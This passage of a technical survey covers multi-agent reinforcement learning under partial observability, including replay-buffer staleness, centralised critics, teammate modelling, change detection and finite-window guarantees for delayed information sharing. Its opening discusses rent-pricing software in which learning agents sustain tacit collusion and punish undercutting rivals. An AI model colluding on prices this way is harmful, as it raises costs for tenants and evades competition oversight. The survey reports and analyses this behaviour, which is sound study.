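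The ban on using competitors' non-public data when the software runs probably matters more than the age limit on training data. It hides signed rents and private discounts, so a landlord who quietly undercuts the others is harder to detect. This resembles the imperfect-monitoring experiment, in which learners could still collude. The age limit alone would do little to stop patient firms that had already learned to punish. If a landlord values money a year from now at 95% of money today, a year's delay reduces the 0.7 punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma example only to about 0.67, still far more than the 0.2 gained by defecting. Q-learning would struggle to discover a punishment that comes so late, but people or more capable programs might not.

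The U.S. Department of Justice states that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' non-public, sensitive data. It fitted the details to the rental market and did not base the 12 months on learning experiments. Twelve months is the most common lease length in the United States, and only about 7% of leases run longer.

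## Cooperative teams with local observations and outdated training data

Members of a team often see much less of one another than the Q-learning sellers did, who saw every price their rivals had just set. A common test uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft, in which each program controls one soldier, sees only the part of the map around it and shares its reward with the rest of the team. Five marines facing five identical enemies do best if they all shoot at the same enemy, because killing it sooner reduces the return fire. But no marine sees the whole battle, and while one marine learns whom to shoot, the other four are changing their behavior too.

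*An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the formal version of this problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, the world is in a state s that the agents do not see. Each agent i chooses an action using only its own history hᵢ, the list of its past actions and observations. The team then gets one reward, which depends on s and all the agents' actions, and each agent gets its own new observation.

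In independent Q-learning, the simplest method, each agent applies the usual update with hᵢ in place of the state and ignores its teammates. Amato notes that it is still an open question when this method converges, and to what.

### How stored experience goes out of date

In games with many possible situations, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Deep Q-learning trains this network on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores what the agent saw, what it did, the reward, and what it saw next for each past step. The network therefore uses each experience many times and does not overfit to the latest few.

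Old records stay valid for an agent alone in a fixed environment, but they can mislead an agent whose teammates change their behavior. Suppose that marines A and B earn a reward of 1 if they shoot at the same enemy and 0 otherwise. B used to aim 20% of its shots at enemy 1 and 80% at enemy 2, and has since reversed these shares. If two-thirds of A's records are old, the average reward across all its records is 0.4 for shooting at enemy 1 and 0.6 for shooting at enemy 2. A therefore shoots at enemy 2 and earns an average of 0.2 per shot, when shooting at enemy 1 would earn 0.8.

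The buffer holds only a window of recent training data, so a shorter one would reflect the change sooner, but it would lose much of the benefit of reusing experience.

### Weights and time stamps

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the long buffer and correct for its age. One of their two remedies, importance sampling, weights each record by how likely the teammates would be to act the same way today:

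weight = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) at the time of the record

As before, π₋ᵢ is the probability that the other agents choose the actions a₋ᵢ. The trainer can calculate this probability because it runs all the agents and has access to their policies. In the example, an old record in which B shot at enemy 1 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one in which B shot at enemy 2 gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average reward for A's old shots at enemy 1 is then (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.8, which is the correct current value.

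The weights become unstable in larger teams. If A has four teammates who all changed like B, an old record in which all four shot at enemy 1 gets a weight of 4⁴ = 256. Only one old record in 625 is like this, but these records carry 41% of the total weight, so the estimate depends on very few records. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept the weights between 0.01 and 2 and, in larger teams, shrank them by taking a root. This makes learning steadier but less accurate. In the two-marine example, cutting the weight of 4 to 2 lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.67. Even without these changes, the weights are exact only if every agent sees the full state.

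Foerster and colleagues' other remedy, which they call a fingerprint, adds two numbers to each observation: the training iteration and the exploration rate, which is the share of random actions the agents were taking at the time. In principle, an agent's Q-values would stop shifting if its network also received the teammates' policies as input. Those policies are neural networks and far too large for this, but A's network only has to distinguish the policies that occur in its buffer. These follow one another in a single sequence, so a time stamp is enough. The network can learn that shooting at enemy 1 is worth 0.2 with an early stamp and 0.8 with a late one. During play, the agent uses the current stamp.

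They tested both remedies in three-on-three and five-on-five marine battles. Agents without a replay buffer did worst throughout, even compared with agents whose uncorrected buffer held partly outdated data. For networks that react only to the current observation, importance weights helped slightly and the fingerprint helped a lot. Using both was no better than using the fingerprint alone.

Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, gained less, and neither remedy helped them in the smaller battle. These networks could already estimate a record's age from its contents. For example, a record in which the marines often moved at random came from early in training.

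*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists other researchers who avoided the problem more directly by training without a buffer, keeping only recent records, or having all agents replay the same stretch of experience together. Amato describes an older rule, distributed Q-learning, which updates a Q-value only if the new estimate is higher. An agent using it ignores low rewards that came from its teammates' mistakes or random exploration. In a game with random rewards, however, one lucky result would raise the estimate permanently.

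The 2017 remedies are now mainly of historical interest. Many teams today learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains on each batch of new experience a few times and then discards it. Teams that keep a long buffer often record every agent's actions in it so a central critic can use them.

### A critic that sees everything

An actor-critic method trains two networks, an actor that serves as the agent's policy and a critic that estimates how good the actor's choices are. The agent needs only the actor during play. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave each agent's critic the observations and actions of all agents, while each actor used only its own observations. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where all this information is available.

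The idea relies on the following identity:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

Once the critic is given the state and every agent's action, the policies π₁ to π_N that produced those actions give no further information about the next state. In the marines example, the critic learns that two shots at the same enemy earn 1 and two shots at different enemies earn 0. This stays true whatever B's policy is, so old records agree with new ones.

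The identity covers only a single step. The long-run value of a state also depends on what the teammates will do later, and this changes as they learn. Lowe and colleagues therefore recalculate the future part of the critic's target whenever they use a record:

y = r + γ Q(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

Here x′ is the recorded next situation, and each aⱼ′ is the action agent j would take there under a slowly updated copy of its latest policy.

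A central critic also cannot give an actor information that the actor lacks during play. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove that if the critics use the agents' histories and have learned the correct values, a central critic and a local one change a local policy in the same direction on average. Suppose B shoots at enemy 1 80% of the time. A local critic that sees only A's side gives A's shot at enemy 1 a value of 0.8. A central critic gives it a value of 1 when B shoots at the same enemy and 0 otherwise. These values also average 0.8, but their standard deviation of 0.4 makes A's updates noisier.

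For the same reason, the critic does not solve coordination on a risky plan. Suppose the team's reward is 2 if both marines attack from the side, −1 if only one does, and 0 if both stay put. If B attacks from the side 10% of the time, attacking from the side is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.7 to A, while staying put is worth −0.1. The central critic correctly values the joint attack at 2, but A's policy still learns to stay put, and so does B's.

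Many cooperative teams are trained with a critic that sees the true state of the game instead of the agents' histories. Lyu and colleagues show that this can bias learning, with no limit on the size of the error. For example, a scout may choose whether to look over a hill. The enemy's position is the same either way, so a critic that sees only the true state values both situations equally, and the scout gets no credit for finding out where the enemy is. They recommend a critic that sees both the state and the histories, which avoids this bias and usually performs well, although its updates are noisier in theory.

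Their experiments found no significant differences between the types of critic on most popular benchmarks. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that local critics regularly gave more robust results. Central critics learn more accurate values from limited data, but steady policy updates mattered more in the games tested. Lyu and colleagues add that little is hidden from the agents in many popular benchmarks, so the bias of state-based critics rarely shows up there.

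### Inferring what teammates see and do

During play, an agent has to work out what its teammates are doing from its own observations. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) presents Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), a method that uses the extra information available in training to teach the agent how to do this.

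LIAM has two parts. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the agent's own observations and actions up to step t and compresses them into a short list of numbers, zₜ. The decoder receives only zₜ and has to reconstruct what the other agents saw and did in that step. The training loss, averaged over the steps of an episode, is

(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the true action)

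The decoder can do well only if zₜ contains useful information about the others, so the encoder learns to extract that information from the agent's own history. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. The agent's policy receives its current observation and zₜ.

Papoudakis and colleagues trained one agent against others that each followed one of ten fixed policies, without telling it which. They used three games:

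- In double speaker-listener, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only its partner's colour. They can send each other messages.
- In level-based foraging, two agents collect food on a 20-by-20 grid, and the learner sees only four cells in each direction. Some food is too heavy for one agent.
- In predator-prey, the learner is the prey and has to escape three predators.

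In all three games, LIAM performed closer to an agent that saw everything the others saw and did, even during play, than to a plain recurrent policy. It also did better than a method designed to identify which of the ten policies it faces, although the two were close in the speaker-listener game, where the policies differ clearly.

In the speaker-listener game, the learner has to infer its own colour to reconstruct what its partner sees. After ten steps, it inferred the colour correctly more than 90% of the time. In one episode, a red agent first inferred that it was blue and moved towards the blue landmark. It corrected itself after about ten steps of sending messages and observing its partner's reactions.

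In the same game, six altered versions of LIAM each did worse than the original. In two, the decoder reconstructed only the partner's actions or only its observations. In two others, the encoder lacked either the learner's own actions or its own observations. A fifth added random variation to zₜ. The sixth, which did worst, reconstructed the learner's own next observation and action instead of the partner's. This suggests that the benefit comes from training on what the partner saw and did, not just from adding a prediction task.

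LIAM cannot infer anything about agents whose actions do not affect what the learner sees. A more important limit here is that the other agents in the experiments never learned. LIAM can identify which of ten fixed policies it faces, but Papoudakis and colleagues did not test whether it can follow teammates whose policies keep changing, and leave this to future work.

### How much history to use

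A policy can use history by taking the last W steps as input, where W is often called the context length. A recurrent policy instead updates a fixed-size memory after every step, so it has no fixed W, although it may forget old steps. A later section covers proofs about policies restricted to a finite window.

According to Amato, a policy that uses only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses history, but it does well if each observation reveals nearly everything that matters. Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019), in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say that memory is useful when an agent has to cooperate or compete with agents it did not train with. They trained a recurrent network to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who favoured different moves in each episode. Within a few hundred episodes, the network did as well as the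 best rule, which is to count the opponent's moves and play whatever beats the most frequent one.

They also warn that agents can do without memory by storing information in the world. For example, a marine that has seen an enemy could move to the left side of a bridge and later infer from its position what it saw. A policy without memory may therefore do well in a game that seems to require memory.

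A longer context does not always help. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Context Length Optimization with Low-Frequency Truncation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed contexts of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps in two exercises from a football simulator. The 64-step context was not the best in either exercise, which they attribute to noise from old observations. The paper's results are inconsistent on which length was best. In the main comparison it was 16 steps for one exercise and 8 for the other, but in a later test it was 32 and 16.

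Duan and colleagues' own method has a central agent that chooses the context length during play. It splits the history of observations into slow and fast fluctuations with a Fourier transform, which writes any sequence as a sum of waves. The slowest component is the average over the whole history, the next describes a single rise and fall, and so on. The central agent sees only the slow components and decides how many of them to pass on to the players, from 0 to 64. Its reward is a weighted average of the players' rewards. Context length here therefore means how much detail the players get about the past, which is not quite the same as a window of the last W steps.

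The adaptive method scored higher than all four fixed context lengths in both football exercises. It also beat the best competing method on three StarCraft maps, by 78.9 to 76.1, 52.7 to 48.1 and 77.9 to 74.3. In a grid-based football game, it scored its first goal at step 41, while three methods with a fixed context of 16 steps scored theirs at steps 47, 56 and 59. It mostly used shorter contexts as it approached the goal.

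These results are hard to interpret because the central agent processes the histories of all players and passes information to each of them during play, which gives the players more than their own local view. Duan and colleagues report also testing a version without this sharing, but its reported scores on the three maps are identical to those of the original method, down to the error margins. One of the two sets is probably a copying mistake, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain if each player used only its own history.

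### Teams that score well without looking

Good scores may also be a poor measure of how a team uses its observations. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* with a simple prediction game for four agents. In each round, each agent sees the last actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action and predicts what the other three will do. The team's reward is the share of correct predictions. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations. They then replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones.

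| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two scripted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because the team had settled on a convention. If all agents stick to a few habitual actions, their teammates can predict them without observing them. Even the agents that could see hardly used their observations or memory. Tessera and colleagues found little mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, between what the agents saw or remembered and what they did. With scripted partners, the scores of all four types roughly halved. The Q-learning sellers also lost most of their extra profit when they met sellers they had not trained with.

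The agents could learn to use their observations when they had to. In another experiment, two agents trained from the start with two scripted partners that cycled through the actions, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The partners began each episode at a random point in the cycle. Recurrent agents learned to recognise and predict the cycles. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

Tessera and colleagues then examined three popular benchmarks:

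- Hanabi is a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own and give each other clues. The agents did use their observations, but those without memory scored nearly as well as recurrent ones. The game displayed the entire discard pile, which may have reduced the need to remember.
- In MABrax, several agents each control some joints of a robot. Agents without memory did better than recurrent ones, and on some robots even blind agents made progress.
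- In a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random starting positions, called SMACv2, recurrent agents did much better than those without memory. Earlier work had found that agents could win many battles in the original version by following a fixed sequence of moves.

A team that will always play together loses nothing by relying on a convention. But a high benchmark score is weak evidence that memory, a longer context or a model of teammates was responsible, unless agents without that ability score clearly lower. This also affects the results of Duan and colleagues, who describe their StarCraft tests as SMACv2. Their three maps have the names of maps from the original benchmark, where it is unclear whether agents need observations.

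In their critique, Tessera and colleagues tested only independent PPO, in which each agent has its own network and critic. Teams with shared networks or central critics might behave differently. One way to discourage fragile conventions, proposed by Lowe and colleagues, is to train several policies per agent and pick one at random for each episode, so that teammates cannot rely on a single set of habits.

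*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind language models, with unfamiliar teammates over repeated episodes. Even when the transformers could see exactly what their teammates did, their scores stayed flat from one episode to the next. The paper suggests that training a standard transformer to predict actions may not teach it to model a partner.

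### Noticing that a teammate has changed

If a teammate's behaviour changes suddenly, an agent can do better by detecting the change and discounting what it learned before. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for detecting such changes during training, using only the team's total reward in each episode. The method averages the last eight totals and tracks how strongly this average fluctuates. In a window of the 25 latest fluctuation values, it compares the newest ten with earlier ones and flags a change if their distributions differ too much.

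The researchers tested it on a speaker-listener game with 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, they changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. Averages over three runs were:

| Detector | Change | Alarms before the change | Episodes until the next alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | reward rule | 10.7 | 251 |
| Full method | colours | 8.3 | 262 |
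| Without the fluctuation step | reward rule | 298 | 104 |
| Without the fluctuation step | colours | 300 | 52 |

A third version, which tested the raw totals, missed the change in two out of three runs. The version without the fluctuation step raised about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. Random alarms at that rate would also come within about 67 episodes of any change, so although this version seems to be the fastest, its short delays are not evidence that it detected anything. The full method raised a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of around 250 episodes is much shorter than random alarms would produce.

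The test did not include a change in a teammate's policy, although such a change could also show up in the rewards. The detector only raises an alarm, and other methods must handle the response. The replay buffer held a million steps, the length of the whole run, so half of its records at the end of training dated from before the change.

A robot working next to another needs to notice within a fraction of a second when the other's behaviour changes. Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, simulated two robot arms that share a small workspace. One arm picks up and places objects, while its partner helps, competes for the object, blocks the way or does almost nothing. In each 200-step episode, the partner switches once between these behaviours, at a random time between steps 30 and 100.

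Their detector, UA-ToM, is a small add-on to an existing control network, which it leaves unchanged. It combines four signals:

- a running summary of the interaction, updated at every step
- a second look at the most recent steps, in case that summary has drifted
- the difference between what the detector expected the partner to do and what it did
- a comparison with the typical pattern of each known behaviour

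From these it estimates the partner's current behaviour and the probability that it has just switched. It trains on labelled examples of all twelve possible switches, and the tests use the same twelve. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds, and the detector needs about 7 of them. The results over five sets of runs were:

| Method | Switches detected within 3 steps | Collisions after the switch, per episode |
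|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 85.7% | 1.01 |
| Transformer | 82.5% | 1.29 |
| LIAM | 62.4% | 0.99 |
| Classical change-point test | 58.1% | 1.06 |
| Standard recurrent network | 33.2% | 1.15 |
| No detection | – | 2.34 |

Every method detected every switch within five steps, so detection differed only in speed. Having a detector cut collisions by 52% on average, but faster detectors did not lead to noticeably fewer collisions than slower ones. LIAM had slightly fewer collisions than UA-ToM.

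The safety benefit also disappeared in longer episodes of 300 steps. The robot without a detector had 2.4 collisions after the switch and spent 5.0 steps dangerously close to its partner, compared with 2.6 collisions and 4.8 steps for UA-ToM. A robot that was told the exact moment of the switch spent 5.3 steps dangerously close. These three times differ by less than the error margins of about one step, so they show little advantage for any of the robots. Naik and colleagues nonetheless emphasise that UA-ToM spent less time close to its partner than the robot told about the switch. They attribute this to UA-ToM's gradual adjustment, since a sudden change of plan can itself bring the arms too close.

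In these tests the partner follows a script and switches once, between behaviours the detector already knows. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) goes a little further and estimates which abilities a partner has. Its method considers several hypotheses at once. After a partner's abilities changed, the method discarded its old estimate, and its new estimate was soon close to the partner's new profile. Teammates who learn usually change a little after every update, so there may be no single moment of change to detect.

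## Games in which information is shared late: guarantees for finite-window policies

The teams in the previous section learned by trial and error, and nobody knew how far their policies were from optimal. When a game's rules are specified exactly, researchers can prove how much of the past an agent needs. That amount depends on what the agents share with one another and how late they share it.

### Why two agents are harder than one

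A partially observed stochastic game has a hidden state, and each agent gets its own observations and may have its own reward. The Dec-POMDP behind the marine battles is the cooperative case, in which all agents share one reward. Play lasts a fixed number of steps, H.

A single agent in such a game can compress its whole history into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, updated with Bayes' rule after every observation. This belief is all it needs to act well. With two agents, a belief over states is not enough, because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. *Exploring the effects of conditioning Independent Q-Learners on the sufficient plan-time statistic* (Mandersloot, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car in the blind spot of the car in front. Even if the self-driving car knows both positions perfectly,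 it should avoid sudden manoeuvres because the other car cannot see it.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that planning for two or more agents with partial observations is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even if the planner knows all the rules. This rules out polynomial-time algorithms, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Planning for one agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out polynomial-time algorithms too.

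The proof encodes a tiling puzzle in a short game. Chance picks two cells of a large grid. The first agent sees only the first cell, the second agent sees only the second, and each names a tile for its cell. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for example because the cells are neighbours and the tiles don't match. Since neither agent knows the other's cell, they can avoid all losses only by agreeing on a tiling of the entire grid in advance. Chance needs only 40 steps to pick two cells from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, but the agents' plan must cover more than a million cells. A single agent who saw both cells could name two tiles that fit.

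### Sharing everything after d steps

Agents often share information with a delay. For example, cars from the same fleet may report road conditions to one another, but the reports take time to arrive. Under delayed sharing, all agents at step t know every observation and action up to step t − d, where d is the delay. Each agent also privately knows its own actions and observations since then, including its current observation.

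The delay in this section is counted from observations, which arrive before the agents act. With d = 1, each agent's only private information is its current observation, and everyone knows all earlier actions. For actions, a delay of d here therefore corresponds to a delay of d − 1 in the earlier sections.

### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn such a team problem into a problem for one decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees the shared record but none of the private information. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of that agent's private information. The agent then takes the action assigned to the information it has.

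The coordinator is a single agent with partial observations, so the usual theory applies. It needs only a belief about the state and everyone's private information, which it cannot see. Working backwards from the last step, it can calculate the best prescriptions for each belief. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every agent knows the shared record and can do the same calculation, provided they all break ties in the same way. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team can do no better by planning another way.

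### Two robots with a one-step delay

Suppose one of two machines, A or B, has a fault. In every round, two robots each go to one machine. They score 1 if both go to the faulty machine and 0 otherwise, and they learn their scores only at the end. Each robot has a sensor that points to the faulty machine 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Between rounds, the fault stays in the same machine with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to the other. With d = 1, each robot sees the other's sensor reading one round late.

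A prescription says what to do after a reading of A and after a reading of B, so there are four: always go to A, always go to B, follow the sensor, or do the opposite. If the shared belief puts the fault at A with probability p, the useful pairs of prescriptions score:

- p if both always go to A
- 1 − p if both always go to B
- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if both follow their sensors

All other pairs do worse than the best of these. The robots should therefore follow their sensors if p is between 0.36 and 0.64, and otherwise go to the more likely machine whatever their sensors show.

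In round 1, p is 0.5, so the robots follow their sensors and score 0.64 on average. They then see each other's readings. If both readings pointed to A, the fault was there with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. The fault may then move, but it is at A in round 2 with probability 85%, so both robots go there. If the readings disagreed, p is 0.5 again and the robots follow their new readings. Their average score in round 2 is 0.785, compared with 0.64 if they never shared readings and 0.877 if they shared them immediately.

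Now suppose that the robots' first readings both pointed to A and their second readings disagreed. In round 3, p is 0.78. A robot whose newest reading points to B calculates a 53% chance that the fault is at B. It should still go to A, because the other robot will go there whatever its own sensor shows, and going to B alone scores nothing.

The method also shortens the search. By round 2, the shared record has four possible contents, and the coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 64 in total. Comparing complete rules would require checking 65,536 pairs, because each robot's rule must cover eight combinations of shared record and private reading.

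### Longer delays

With d = 1, a belief about the state is enough for the coordinator, since the state determines how likely each private observation is. Witsenhausen conjectured that a similar simplification holds for longer delays, but Varaiya and Walrand disproved this. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) describes their counterexample, which has two team members, three steps and a delay of two. With d = 2, each agent's last action is also private, and the others need to estimate it from the rule the agent was following. *Optimal Decentralized Control with Asymmetric One-Step Delayed Information Sharing* (2013) credits Nayyar and others with the first solution for general delays, which uses a belief about both the state and the private information.

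A longer delay also makes prescriptions much bigger. With two observations and two actions, an agent has 2 possible private histories for d = 1, 8 for d = 2 and 32 for d = 3. The number of possible prescriptions per agent is 2 to the power of the number of histories, which is 4, 256 and about 4.3 billion respectively.

If the agents have different goals, the coordinator looks for prescriptions that form an equilibrium. For this case, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, require that the shared belief not depend on the agents' past policies. This holds when the delay is d = 1, because all past actions are public. If actions stay private for longer, an agent could secretly deviate, and the others would then update their beliefs using a rule it no longer follows. To avoid this, in their examples with longer delays, the agent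 whose information arrives late cannot affect the state.

### When old history can be dropped

The shared record grows with every step, and so does the coordinator's problem. Keeping only a finite window of recent history solves this if the distant past hardly affects the current belief. This condition is called filter stability, where the filter is the rule that updates the belief.

To see why old information fades, suppose that nobody reads the sensors. After one step, an observer who was certain that the fault was at A gives A a 90% chance, while one who was certain that it was at B gives A a 10% chance. The gap between them has shrunk from 100 to 80 points, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.8 per step. After k steps it is 0.8ᵏ, which first falls below 0.01 at k = 21, so by then the observers agree to within one percentage point, whatever they believed at the start.

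An agent can then drop everything older, but the number of possible histories is still large. With two actions and two observations, there are 4 combinations per step and 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible histories of 21 steps. That number is far smaller than the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 steps, and it does not grow with the length of the game, but a policy stored as a table would still need an entry for each 21-step history.

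Observations can drive beliefs apart. Suppose two observers put the chance of A at 0% and 10%. Before the next reading, their estimates move to 10% and 18%. If the reading points to A, they rise to 31% and 47%, so the gap has grown from 10 to 16 points. A strict version of filter stability requires the gap to shrink by a constant factor after every possible observation. It holds when the state changes enough and the observations are noisy enough, which rules out the robots' sensors.

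Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, take nearly the opposite route for a single agent. They assume that observations are informative, in the sense that any two different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations:

‖difference in predicted observations‖ ≥ γ × ‖difference in beliefs‖

For one robot's sensor, γ is 0.6. The gap between beliefs then provably shrinks exponentially on average, however the state moves. A window whose length grows logarithmically with the desired accuracy is enough, and planning takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N) for a problem of size N, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential.

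### When agents' beliefs disagree

Neither condition is enough when there are several agents. Filter stability concerns two beliefs that start out different and are updated on the same observations, whereas two agents start with the same belief and receive different observations. In round 1, the robots' readings differ 32% of the time, and when they do, one robot puts the chance of A at 80% and the other at 20%. Each robot can forget its distant past without harming its estimate of the fault's location, but it also has to predict the other robot's action, which depends on readings that only the other robot has seen.

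Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the agents share information but their observations are uninformative, or if their joint observations are informative but they share nothing. In the first case, full sharing turns a team into a single agent that still has a hard problem. A construction that Bernstein and colleagues use for a related proof illustrates the second case. It starts with a single agent that can see almost nothing and adds a second agent that sees the state exactly but has only one action and cannot communicate. The two agents together observe everything, but the first agent's problem is as hard as before.

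When both conditions hold, Liu and Zhang obtain a quasi-polynomial algorithm by applying the coordinator method to a finite window of the shared record. It finds approximate Nash equilibria in zero-sum and cooperative games, and weaker, correlated equilibria in other games. A second algorithm learns these equilibria from play without knowing the rules in advance. The delay can grow logarithmically with H without changing the order of the complexity.

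The complexity grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the shared record contains every agent's actions and observations. If each agent has two actions and two observations, one agent has four possible combinations per step, and ten agents have 4¹⁰, or about a million.

An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome for a team. When the robots believe that the fault is at A with probability 85%, always going to B is an equilibrium too, because neither gains by changing alone, but they score only 0.15. Finding the best pair of prescriptions is NP-hard even for two agents, so Liu and Zhang need further assumptions to guarantee the team's best result, such as that only one agent at a time can influence the state. Mandersloot's Q-learners got out of poor equilibria in a small test game by choosing their rules in sequence, so that the second learner knew the first one's current rule.

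### Learning without sharing anything

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, May 2026) removes the need for sharing information by restricting the game. Each player has its own hidden state, which depends only on its own actions and chance, and its observations depend only on that state. Players affect one another only through their rewards. For example, when several devices send data over one radio channel, each device's queue depends on its own transmissions and newly arriving data, but simultaneous transmissions interfere.

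This decoupling removes the problem of inconsistent beliefs. A player's observations contain no information about another player's state, so the player has nothing to infer about the others' histories. It needs to know only the average reward of each of its actions against the others' current policies.

The rewards must also form a potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes its state or action, its reward changes by exactly as much as a common function does. Fully cooperative games qualify because the shared reward can serve as this function. Jordan and Kamgarpour also assume strict filter stability, under which the gap between beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − ρ times its size at each step.

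They then define a second game whose state is the list of all players' windows. A window holds the player's last W observations and the W − 1 actions between them, so 21 shrinking steps need W = 22, and the number of possible windows is 8.8 trillion. The transitions use the belief that a player would have if the game had started at the beginning of its window. If policies form an equilibrium of this window game, no player in the original game can gain more than

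8H²(1 − ρ)^(W − 1)

by switching to any other policy, including one that uses the full history. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. With a factor of 0.8 and 100 steps, bringing this below 1 point, or 1% of the maximum total, takes W = 52. With 1,000 steps, 1% takes W = 62. The window hardly grows with the length of the game, but for short games the bound may require the entire history.

All players run the same learning algorithm without communicating. They keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes, apart from occasional random actions. Each player then uses its own record to estimate how its windows follow one another and the reward from each action, calculates the best action for every window, and moves its policy slightly towards those actions. The steps are small because players who all switch to best replies at once can cycle through the same policies.

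The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, at least one of the policies produced during learning is an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, since the players may not know which one it is. The complexity is quasi-polynomial rather than exponential in the number of players. The guarantee further requires every observation to have some minimum probability in every state, which players can ensure by adding noise to their observations. The players' policies must also visit often enough the windows that a best reply would visit. Finding games where this holds is an open problem, according to Jordan and Kamgarpour.

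The theorem requires far too many episodes per batch to be practical. For W = 22, two actions, a minimum observation probability of 0.2 and an error of 0.1, it requires more than 10⁹⁰, before counting several other factors. The algorithm did converge in simulations of a transmission game and a cooperative grid game, and longer windows brought it closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

| | Liu and Zhang | Jordan and Kamgarpour |
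|---|---|---|
| Agents share | all but some recent information | nothing |
| Games with a Nash guarantee | zero-sum and cooperative | potential games with decoupled dynamics |
| Why old history fades | informative joint observations | filter stability, by assumption |
| Cost as agents are added | exponential | not exponential |

Decoupling excludes many games, such as those in which marines shoot at the same enemies or robots push the same box, because the players change one another's situation. It also means that the window covers only the player's own past and not the others' actions, so no player can punish a defection or copy a partner during an episode. The players respond to one another only between batches, through their average rewards.

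### Forgetting without a window

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasi-polynomial time was close to the best possible, because a much faster algorithm would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. That argument no longer works because OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it. A polynomial-time planner is therefore an open possibility again, although the refutation does not provide one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

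Planning can also take quasi-polynomial time when the effect of old history does not fade quickly. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) constructs a single-agent problem in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states, so a short window fails. Its planning method requires only that the agent can guess the current state from its current observation with at least some fixed probability of being right. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that three in a row are all wrong is 0.8%. The agent does not know which guesses were right, so it keeps a probability distribution over how many steps ago the last correct guess occurred, along with the recent observations and actions. This summary is enough for near-optimal planning, even though the exact belief may depend on the whole history.

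Dobson and colleagues do not consider games. Their method might extend to delayed sharing because the coordinator is a single agent, but it would have to estimate the agents' private information as well as the state.

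## Language models shown between 0 and 80 past rounds

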